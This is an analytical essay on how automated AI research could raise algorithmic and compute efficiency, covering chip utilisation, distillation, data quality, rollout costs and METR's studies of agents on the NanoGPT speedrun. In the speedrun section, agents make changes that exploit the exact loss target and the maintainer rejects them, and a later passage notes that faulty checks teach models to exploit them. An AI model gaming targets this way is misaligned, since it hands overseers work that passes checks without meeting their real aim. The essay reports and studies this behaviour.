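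Most published estimates of algorithmic efficiency, including those of Hernandez and Brown and of Ho and colleagues, count FLOP, so they leave out utilisation. In the expression *K* × *A*^η, better learning per operation raises *A*, while better utilisation raises *K* because the same chips deliver more useful research compute.

### Getting more operations out of a chip

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, but its arithmetic would take only 40 at the chip's peak rate. Another 25 milliseconds go to slow kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as multiplying two matrices, and to waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. The chip spends 20 milliseconds exchanging results with other chips and 15 idle, waiting for the next batch of data. A better way of dividing the work among chips might remove most of the 20 milliseconds, and a faster data loader most of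 the 15. Removing every delay would cut the step to 40 milliseconds, a 2.5× speedup. That is the most any workload running at 40% of peak can gain this way, and real workloads would gain less.

Lower-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits, raises a chip's peak speed. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In the example, using 8-bit numbers would cut the arithmetic to 20 milliseconds and raise the greatest possible gain from 2.5× to 5×. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and travel faster between chips. But their rounding errors can make training unstable, so a laboratory has to check that the model still learns as well as before.

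Not every workload benefits from each of these changes. An experiment on a single chip has no communication between chips to speed up, while a frontier run on thousands of chips may lose a lot of time to it. Start-up takes a larger share of the time in short experiments, since a test that trains for five minutes may spend another two loading data and preparing its code. A faster kernel helps any workload that uses it. Inference usually tolerates low precision better than training does, because rounding errors do not build up over thousands of parameter updates.

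These differences affect how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. If utilisation rises equally everywhere and the laboratory uses the gain to enlarge its frontier run, Whitfill and Wu's cancellation applies and the number of such experiments stays the same. But engineers probably put much more effort into tuning a frontier run than into tuning a recently written experiment. If automated engineers raised the utilisation of experiments from 20% to 40% of peak while the frontier run stayed at 40%, the laboratory could run twice as many near-frontier experiments. It could make this gain only once, because a second doubling would require 80% of peak.

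### Learning more from each operation

A better optimiser lets a model reach the same loss in fewer parameter updates. A better architecture learns more from the same number of operations or skips operations that contribute little. A better training recipe might change the learning rate over the run or divide compute differently between model size and data. Better data can also help a model learn more per operation, although producing it may take compute.

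Whether such a gain helps small experiments depends on how it varies with scale. The optimiser Muon is an encouraging case because it helps both small experiments and large runs. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, according to METR's April 2026 review of the contest.

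An optimiser works only during training, so a better one reduces the compute needed for inference only if the laboratory uses the gain to train a smaller model that performs equally well. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, infer from the Chinchilla results that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. The lower figure follows from the rule that training compute grows with the square of model size, so a quarter of the compute trains a model half as large.

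| Gain | Small experiments | Frontier run | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels | Yes, if they use the same routines | Yes | Yes, if it uses the same routines |
| Less idle time | Often large, because of start-up | Yes | Depends on how steady demand is |
| Better communication | Little or none on one chip | Often large | Only if the model spans several chips |
| Lower precision | Yes | Yes, if training stays stable | Usually the easiest case |
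| Better optimiser or recipe | Less if the gain grows with scale | Yes | Only through a smaller model |
| Better architecture | Less if the gain grows with scale | Yes | Often, if each output takes less arithmetic |

### How far learning efficiency could go

Nobody knows the ceiling on learning efficiency, but Davidson and Houlden estimate that it is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the algorithms that labs will have when AI can first automate AI research. They reach this range in two stages.

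They first compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and assume that the first AI system able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train and will match a human expert when it runs on similar compute. Human learning would then be 10,000 times more efficient. Both numbers are uncertain, so they give a range of two to six orders of magnitude for the gap.

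They then list reasons why human learning is itself inefficient and guess a range for each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More training data relative to the size of the network | 10× to 100,000× |
| Using only relevant data | 3× to 10× |
| Better-quality data | 3× to 300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3× to 10× |
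| Better basic learning algorithms | 3× to 30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3× to 10× |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000× and the high ones to about 9 × 10¹³×, or roughly 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the two to six orders from the comparison with humans gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

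The largest factor in the list is also one of the least well supported. It comes from treating the brain as a transformer with about 10¹⁴ parameters, one per synapse, trained on about a billion data points, one per second for 30 years. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 pieces of text per parameter, so the brain would have far too little data for its size. But a second of sight and sound is not obviously equivalent to one piece of text, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio for a brain might be completely different. Leaving the factor out changes the range only to about 5 to 15, partly because they had already lowered the top of the range.

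Overlap between the gains matters more. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, all the changes since the LSTM together gave about two thirds of the gain predicted from their separate effects, measured in orders of magnitude. If the gains beyond human learning overlapped as much, the range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude would shrink to between just under 3 and about 9. The top would then be close to the 10 that Davidson and Houlden chose. The refinements since the first transformer overlapped much more, and together gave less than a quarter of the predicted gain on the same scale. The analogy is crude, but it suggests that the low end of 6 is not cautious.

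The starting points are also uncertain. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP covers one lifetime and omits the evolution that shaped the brain. If the first system able to automate research took 10²⁶ FLOP to train instead of 10²⁸, the gap to human learning would be two orders of magnitude smaller. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest measured gain they know of is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model equivalent to GPT-2.

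Davidson and Houlden's range refers to increases in capability at fixed training compute, not reductions in the compute needed for a fixed capability. If it referred to reductions, sixteen orders of magnitude would shrink a 10²⁸ FLOP training run to 10¹² FLOP, which an H100 performs in a thousandth of a second, and nobody expects to train the equivalent of a human expert in that time. So even if the range is right, it doesn't mean that fixed-capability experiments could use a million times less compute. The limit on those savings could be much lower, and the estimate does not address it.

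### When AI speeds up only one of two costs

Utilisation and learning efficiency multiply, so a laboratory that has exhausted one can still gain fully from the other. Costs inside a run behave differently because they add. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two sub-algorithms whose efficiencies, *A*₁ and *A*₂, combine as

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose a model needs 50 units of compute for pre-training and 50 for reinforcement learning, and AI systems make reinforcement learning ten times more efficient every year but leave the efficiency of pre-training unchanged.

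| Year | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Overall gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82× |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.09× |
| 3 | 50 | 0.05 | 50.05 | 1.01× |

Progress in the first year looks like the start of an explosion. It then almost stops, even though AI keeps improving its half of the work just as fast, and the total gain can never exceed 2×. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

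A small improvement in one part raises overall efficiency by the size of that improvement times the part's share of the total cost. A 1% improvement in reinforcement learning raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start, 0.09% after one year and 0.01% after two. The feedback weakens because better reinforcement learning adds less and less to the capability of the AI systems that improve it. Progress picks up again only if AI also starts to improve pre-training.

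Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as speeding up inference, and least with work whose results take many, such as designing new architectures. An engineer can time a new kernel in seconds and confirm that its output has not changed, but testing a new architecture requires training models with it, possibly large ones. Improving utilisation therefore uses little experiment compute, so it suits automated researchers working on fixed hardware. But the gains are limited. A kernel running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, so improving it would produce only a short spurt of progress even if it accounted for all the compute used.

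The model assumes that the laboratory keeps needing the same amount of each part. But if reinforcement learning took less compute, the laboratory might do far more of it on the same pre-trained model. That would make the stall less severe for as long as the extra training kept improving the AI.

### A faster kernel and a faster training script

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used to train Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. This gain in utilisation clearly transfers to real work because it came from a production run. Experiments that use the same kernel would benefit by a similarly small amount. In a July study, METR (2026) warns that contributions like this are hard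 to compare with human effort, and that developers mostly report their successes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a much larger figure. Before each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3×. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52×. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

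These gains are probably mostly in utilisation, since the model has to speed up the code it is given without breaking it. If they came entirely from utilisation, with the same operations at the same precision, the starting code must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak rate. Developers would not run a frontier model at such low utilisation. Anthropic similarly says in a footnote that the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and is not a real-world training speedup.

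The comparison between models is more informative than the 52×, because every model started from the same task. It shows that AI systems have become very good at removing waste from small training programs. Some of a laboratory's experiments probably contain similar waste, since researchers have little reason to tune code they will run a few times and throw away. If automated engineers could raise such experiments from 20% of peak to 50%, the laboratory could run 2.5 times as many on the same chips. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.4, this would raise the ceiling on the pace of research from 5.7× to about 14×, as long as the frontier run did not grow too.

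### Two kinds of gain in the GPT-2 figure

METR's April review reports a 707× speedup since 2019 in training a model equivalent to GPT-2 on fixed hardware, a figure it attributes to Parker Whitfill. The improvement is sometimes described as a fall in compute, but it also includes gains in utilisation, such as a switch to a 16-bit number format and a faster kernel for attention, the step in which a transformer relates pieces of text to each other. Whitfill estimates that the FLOP needed fell by only about 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

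Over seven years, those rates compound to between 27× and 41×. That leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for better use of the chips, which is about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A workload that started above 6% of peak could not have gained 17× unless the peak also rose. The change in number format raised it, but a laboratory can make that switch only once.

Separating faster use of chips from better learning per operation weakens the case that compute needs are falling as fast for small experiments as for frontier runs. Counted in FLOP, the GPT-2 rate is close to the 1.5× a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small runs. With a frontier rate of 2.5× a year, the GPT-2 rate implies a pass-through of about 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the 1.5× rate.

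Hans Gundlach estimates a similar yearly rate for FLOP but a total fall in cost of about 75×, nearly ten times less than Whitfill's 700× speedup. His figures leave only a factor of two or three for everything except learning efficiency. The FLOP estimate is therefore better supported than the 700× speedup.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun shows more clearly what AI systems can add to code that people have already improved. Contestants use eight H100s to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on web text, and the shortest time wins. They can make faster use of the chips or improve learning per operation. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

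METR's April review grouped the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×. Most of the gain therefore came from catching up with known methods. Record 12, for example, gained 30% by adopting a newly released software tool for attention.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two of the agents, Locus and Aster, improved kernels. Hiverge improved distributed training and changed a connection inside the network. Station adjusted the learning rate and the order of training data, and discovered that compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the program's settings for months. METR judged all four contributions real but fairly shallow, and as shallow as a random sample of recent human ones. Finding silent errors might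 be the most transferable of these skills, because a laboratory's experiments depend on the code doing what researchers think it does.

For the July study, METR ran six AI models on the contest without human help. Each run started from record 78, at about 86 seconds, with 32 H100s available, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on AI use and experiments. METR then compared the results with people's progress. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, it concluded that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain.

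The study's main measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people only on budgets below it. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had none, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. After a full run, Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would have paid for an improvement of about 4%.

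The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. The size of the improvement is more certain because METR measured it by rerunning the code.

Of the ten main changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made, eight reduced the arithmetic needed to reach the target, one fixed a crash, and one improved utilisation. The utilisation change was a faster data loader, worth about 0.4%, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs. The contest's maintainer liked this change best. He would have accepted about 70% of the changes but described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes that only exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. Allowing for the rejected changes,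 the useful gain was about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

Little of this would carry over to a laboratory's own experiments. The best schedule for a 124-million-parameter model is unlikely to be the best for a model a thousand times larger, and one attempt at the speedrun uses at most 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The faster data loader would help other small experiments with the same weakness. But improvements to the speedrun are unusually hard to find after two years of work by dozens of people, and agents may find more in a laboratory's less polished code.

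METR also had to avoid contamination, in which a model already knows the answers. In earlier runs that started from record 12, models reproduced improvements that people had made later, and Claude Opus 4.7 referred to them as known. When METR asked about records after number 78, no model could name any, but METR could not rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two people METR interviewed had spent $3,000–4,000 each on chips for 25 records between them, or about $300 a record, compared with around $3,600 for the 24 hours of labour that a record typically took. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. Agents relied more on trial and error, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings. When labour becomes cheap, trial and error replaces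 some of the thinking that used to come before an experiment, and experiment compute becomes the main cost even on a problem where it was a small part of the cost for people.

METR blames part of this on its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to the chips and no reason to use them sparingly. It expects a better set-up to lower the cost but not to increase the agents' largest speedup. Newer models may do better. The Decoder points out that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends.

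## Distillation and better data as compute borrowed from stronger models

A laboratory can also reduce the compute an experiment needs by using a model it has already trained. A strong model can write training text for a weaker one, select good text for it, or correct its work, and the weaker model then reaches a given capability with far less compute. However, most published figures exclude the large amount of compute used to train the stronger model.

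### How a weaker model learns from a stronger one

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns which word came next in each text. In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next word. If a text reads "she poured the tea into a cup", a model in ordinary training learns only that "cup" came next, while a student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that "mug" would have been reasonable and "shoe" would not. The student therefore learns more from the same text.

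A teacher model can also write training material, called synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In model-based filtering, a small model scores web pages and discards the low-scoring ones. One standard filter keeps about 2% of the raw text.

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a problem and the teacher grades every word of the attempt. Reinforcement learning usually gives one grade for the whole attempt, which shows that the answer was wrong but not where the mistake occurred. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning to learning chess only from wins and losses, and the teacher's grades to a program that rates every move. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use the method in post-training.

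### What the published savings leave out

The classic example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to figures Ho quotes in his essay for Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so the apparent gain of more than 30× leaves out the compute used to train the original model.

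Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth as many.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the exercise in a simpler form and counted FLOP. Its student had already trained on 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on the same test. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70%, using 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher. The lab extrapolated that the student would have needed about 2 million worked solutions to reach that score without distillation. Training on them would have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a teacher would have used another 3.4 × 10²¹ to write them. The compute saving is therefore 9×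 if the solutions already exist and about 30× if a teacher has to write them.

Neither figure includes the teacher's own training. MIRI estimates that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a related model that does less arithmetic per word than the teacher, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 4,700 times as much as the whole distillation run. Thinking Machines Lab says it used the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher because it did slightly better, but counted the FLOP as if it had used the 32-billion-parameter one. The student was the unfinished version of the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the distillation largely recovered abilities that Alibaba had already developed.

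*Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) counts more of the compute used in distillation than most comparisons do. Its student is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learns to carry out science tasks in a simulated world. Training a teacher with reinforcement learning and then training the student took 1,217 chip-hours, of which the student's training took only 47. With a ready-made teacher, the total was 281 chip-hours, and the student succeeded on 46% of tasks instead of 39%. Neither total includes the models' pre-training. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), which is more typical, reports 16 to 37 chip-hours for its students and states that this excludes the teacher's reinforcement learning.

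### Sharing out the teacher's cost

If a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch, the apparent gain is 30×. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the real gain depends on how many students that compute is divided among.

| Teacher's training charged to | Compute per student (FLOP) | Gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 30× |
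| 1,000 students | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 27× |
| 100 students | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 15× |
| 10 students | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7× |
| One student | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 0.3× |

With a single student, distillation uses more than three times as much compute as training from scratch. It breaks even at about four students.

A laboratory that wanted only one student would choose a smaller teacher, but even the best choice would leave it worse off than ordinary training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fits a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its data and its teacher's loss. When the compute budget had to cover both a new teacher and one student, the student always ended up worse than a model of the same size trained from scratch with the whole budget. If the teacher already exists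 or has other uses, distillation gives a better student up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. Above that amount, ordinary training catches up even when the teacher's compute is not counted. The 30× in the example would therefore shrink if the laboratory gave its student more compute.

Busbridge and colleagues also count the compute used to run the teacher during distillation. Training a model on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it on that text, so a teacher three times the student's size doubles the compute needed to train the student. In the example, that would cut the gain from 30× to 15× if the teacher's own training is not counted, and from 15× to 10× if that training is shared among a hundred students. A laboratory can reduce the extra compute by storing and reusing the teacher's answers. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*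 (2026) reports that stored answers cut training time by a factor of 10.6 on search tasks and 11.5 on mathematics, compared with running the teacher throughout.

### Cheap experiments behind the frontier

How much of the teacher's training compute to count depends on the question. Measurements of how fast algorithms improve should include it, because otherwise a saving made possible by a huge earlier run looks like a better method. A laboratory planning experiments on fixed hardware needs to count only the new compute each experiment takes. It has already used the 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model for release, so using that model as a teacher takes no further training compute and the saving is real.

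Distillation saves compute only up to roughly the teacher's level. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted, a student's loss approaches its teacher's as the student's size and data grow without limit, though some students in their experiments did better than their teachers. They also found that, past some point, a small student learns less as its teacher gets stronger.

Ho points out in a note to his Epoch AI essay that a frontier run meant to exceed every existing model has no stronger model to learn from. If a developer's largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets it reproduce that model with less compute, but not get a better model out of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule may have exceptions when a developer combines distillation with further training. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

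Distillation therefore does not fit the expression *K* × *A*^η well. It can raise the number of experiments at or below the teacher's level 30-fold without changing *A* at the frontier, and no value of η describes that. Treating distillation as a separate saving for some experiments is simpler.

Reinforcement-learning trials are the most promising of these, because a distilled small model can succeed often enough to distinguish a good training method from a bad one. But if the teacher learned its skills through reinforcement learning, the student may already have picked up much of what it was supposed to learn in the trial.

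Distillation helps less with pre-training experiments. If researchers want to know which network design learns best from raw text, training students to copy a teacher mainly shows which design copies best, and the answer may be different for a frontier run without a teacher. Suppose every idea needs two trials, one that can use a teacher and one that can't, and each takes 1 unit of compute. A laboratory with 100 units can check 50 ideas. If distillation cuts the compute for the first trial by a factor of 30, the laboratory can check about 97, which is less than twice as many. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.4, the ceiling on the pace of research would rise from 5.7× to about 11×.

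The limit rises each time the laboratory finishes a better frontier model, because it can then use that model to train the next set of students. Experiments that use little compute can therefore follow the frontier, though always at least one model behind it.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

The same distinction explains much of the gap between estimates of algorithmic progress. MIRI defines catch-up progress as how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. It defines frontier progress as how much algorithmic improvements raise the capabilities of the best models for a given growth in compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how an old method would have performed with much more compute than anyone has used with it.

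MIRI's 60× a year is a catch-up rate for models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median across capability levels is lower, at 16×. The post's forecast for the following year, which takes other evidence into account, is about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers can learn from a stronger model's outputs and already know that the capability is possible.

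As a check, MIRI compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much training compute, and did better on the tests. That is close to the 60× trend. But MIRI estimates that the newer model cost about $38 to run through the tests, compared with $3.40 for the older one, because it writes much longer answers. The extra inference compute offsets some of the savings in training compute.

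In the comments, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed the two models Shah named, which left the median at 16× and lowered the average to 44×, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this. He still thinks the estimate is too high because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests and to use long answers in place of training compute. He agrees that 3× a year is too low for catch-up.

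If frontier efficiency rose 3× a year and catch-up ran at 16×, the pass-through to experiments at levels already reached would be about 2.5. The small-run experiments by Gundlach and colleagues gave only about 0.44. The two figures are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss in models that had no teacher, while MIRI measured test scores in models that may have learned from stronger ones. But 2.5 is probably too high even for catch-up because it leaves out the teachers and most post-training. Some of the models may also do well on the tests without being equally useful for research.

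### How much algorithmic progress is data progress

Better data is an attractive way to make experiments more efficient because a laboratory can prepare a dataset once and use it in every later run. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He thinks forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately, since "algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

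His main example is Qwen3, which he says uses nearly the same design and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to more data, chosen and often written to teach the skills that people test. He also cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which improved at a fixed size, and the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each took in roughly $1 billion a year, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He compares the newer models to a child prepared for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 would probably still know more than they do about obscure forum posts from 2008.

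Millidge says his evidence is not detailed. He proposed a direct test, training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. An experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, comes close to this. The experimenters combined seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years. They used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they could not compare loss fairly across collections. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and better recipes gave 3.7×.

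Switching both the recipe and the data from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions gave a gain of about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so improvements in data and recipes seem to overlap, much as the changes to the transformer did. The test was also small, since one H100 can do 10¹⁹ FLOP in less than three hours. The experimenters warn that model improvements may have mattered mainly by making much larger runs possible, which a test this small can't show. They also left out synthetic data, the part of Millidge's argument that Ho finds strongest.

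Data gains may also shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a study that Forethought describes, compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of web text with models trained on the parts of it that each of five standard filters kept. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. The largest models even learned from pages whose words had been shuffled. From a series of larger samples, the researchers estimated that one standard filter would stop being worthwhile on the full 240-trillion-token collection at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so filtering should still help frontier runs for some time.

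Ho finds the case for data plausible but incomplete. He calculates that at 10× a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain, which seems too much for designs that look so similar. Better data, synthetic data and distillation could explain some of that gain. But several studies he collected tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. MIRI notes that the Rosetta Stone paper got similar results with and without distilled models, although nobody outside the labs can reliably tell which models are distilled. When Ho and colleagues tried to split their own estimate, most of the gain seemed to come from better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

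If Millidge is right, a good part of further progress may be within reach of automated research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past data improvements seem like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Those comparisons would still take experiment compute, but the GPT-2-sized runs in the data experiment suggest that useful ones can be small.

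### Whether verified answers remove the limit

Reinforcement learning with verified answers may let a model go beyond its teacher. A program can confirm that code passes its tests even if no existing model could have written that code. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts. It makes 1,000 attempts, a program keeps the roughly 100 correct ones, and a student trains only on those. The student may then succeed more than 10% of the time without a stronger model to learn from, because the extra attempts produced the correct examples that a stronger teacher would have supplied.

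In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, reinforcement learning raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved in a single attempt, but the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%. Distillation raised that second share to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while distillation seems to have added an ability it lacked. The evidence is thin, because the test has 30 problems and the difference is one problem.

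Ho is unsure whether AI systems could cause a software intelligence explosion just by building better environments, the simulated tasks and automatic checks used in reinforcement learning. He adds that improvements in data could also depend on scale. Environments currently take a lot of human work. Millidge describes laboratories paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and building exact copies of popular websites for models to practise on. He expects that covering every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive, and thinks the need for it suggests that current models lack some general ability to learn.

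AI systems that could write good environments would remove much of the expense, but they wouldn't resolve Millidge's doubt that this training produces general learning. If training on a thousand software tasks only makes a model better at similar tasks, a laboratory needs new environments for every skill it wants, including AI research skills, where an automatic check may require a training run. A faulty check would also teach the model to exploit the fault. The laboratory would have to train on the new environments to find out which ones help, so even if they were free, testing them would use compute needed for other experiments.

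## The cost of rollouts and evaluations in experiments

To test a new reinforcement-learning environment, a laboratory has a model attempt its tasks thousands of times, and the model generates text for every attempt. Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, and agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, can write far more. After training, researchers have to run the model many more times to find out whether it has improved. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency mostly count training compute, so they miss much of the compute in an experiment like this.

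### What one reinforcement-learning trial costs

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task. Each step of reinforcement learning takes several rollouts for every task in a batch, then grading and an update to the model's parameters (its weights), so the cost of a trial is roughly

(steps × tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + grading + weight updates.

Suppose a trial has 200 steps, each with 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at every task. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the model generates 16 billion tokens. At $5 of chip time per million tokens, generating them costs $80,000, and the weight updates might add $20,000. The 8,000 rollouts per step are realistic, since *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports about that many for a typical model with 32 billion parameters.

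Updating a model on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, but generating the text usually takes longer than the update. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this is because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can process a finished text all at once. *SortedRL* (2026) adds that generation is limited mainly by how fast the chip can read from memory. In many systems, the update also can't start until the longest text in the batch is finished.

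Generation therefore takes a larger share of the time when attempts are longer. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes training two models to reason in Cantonese, reports that generation took 23–37% of the time in a low-compute first stage and 81–87% in a second stage with long reasoning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% for fairly short responses and 58% for longer ones, and cites other measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90%. Harder problems can also lengthen attempts. *Frontier Learning* (2026) tests a method that picks problems at the edge of a model's ability. On a dice task, responses averaged 1,383 tokens instead of 877 and training took 27.8 hours instead of 18.7, though the method did not consistently lengthen responses on other tasks.

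### When only training gets cheaper

If an experiment uses 80 units of compute for training and 20 for rollouts, an algorithm that cuts training compute tenfold reduces the total from 100 units to 28, a factor of 3.6. The rollouts still take 20 units however efficient training becomes, so training gains alone cannot reduce the total more than fivefold. The pass-through η is about 0.55 for the tenfold gain and 0.34 for a hundredfold gain. If training took 20 units and rollouts 80, the tenfold gain would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.2.

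This 5× limit assumes that the model stays the same size, for example because a laboratory wants to test a change on the model it plans to release. If researchers instead use the gain to train a smaller, equally capable model, Davidson and Houlden's more cautious rule implies that the rollouts fall from 20 units to about 6, and the whole experiment uses 7× less compute.

### What developers have measured

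The fullest public account is *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which records the chip-hours used at every stage of building OLMo 3, a family of open models. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82.2%. Cunningham and colleagues cited a high ratio of experiments to final training for the same models.

| Stage | Development (million chip-hours) | Final runs (million chip-hours) |
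|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.79 | 1.28 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.42 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning on examples and preferences | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating rollouts | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Rollouts took 12% of the development compute, which leaves room for a larger saving than in the hypothetical 80/20 experiment. If everything else needed a tenth of the compute, the total would fall by a factor of 4.8, and further efficiency gains outside rollouts could raise that to at most about 8. But the table leaves out about 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the developers used to write synthetic training data and filter out problems that were too easy. Those chips drew about a third as much power as an H100. If an hour on one counts as a third of an H100 hour, and all of this work counts as development,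 the share for generating text rises to about 29%. The account also doesn't list evaluations separately.

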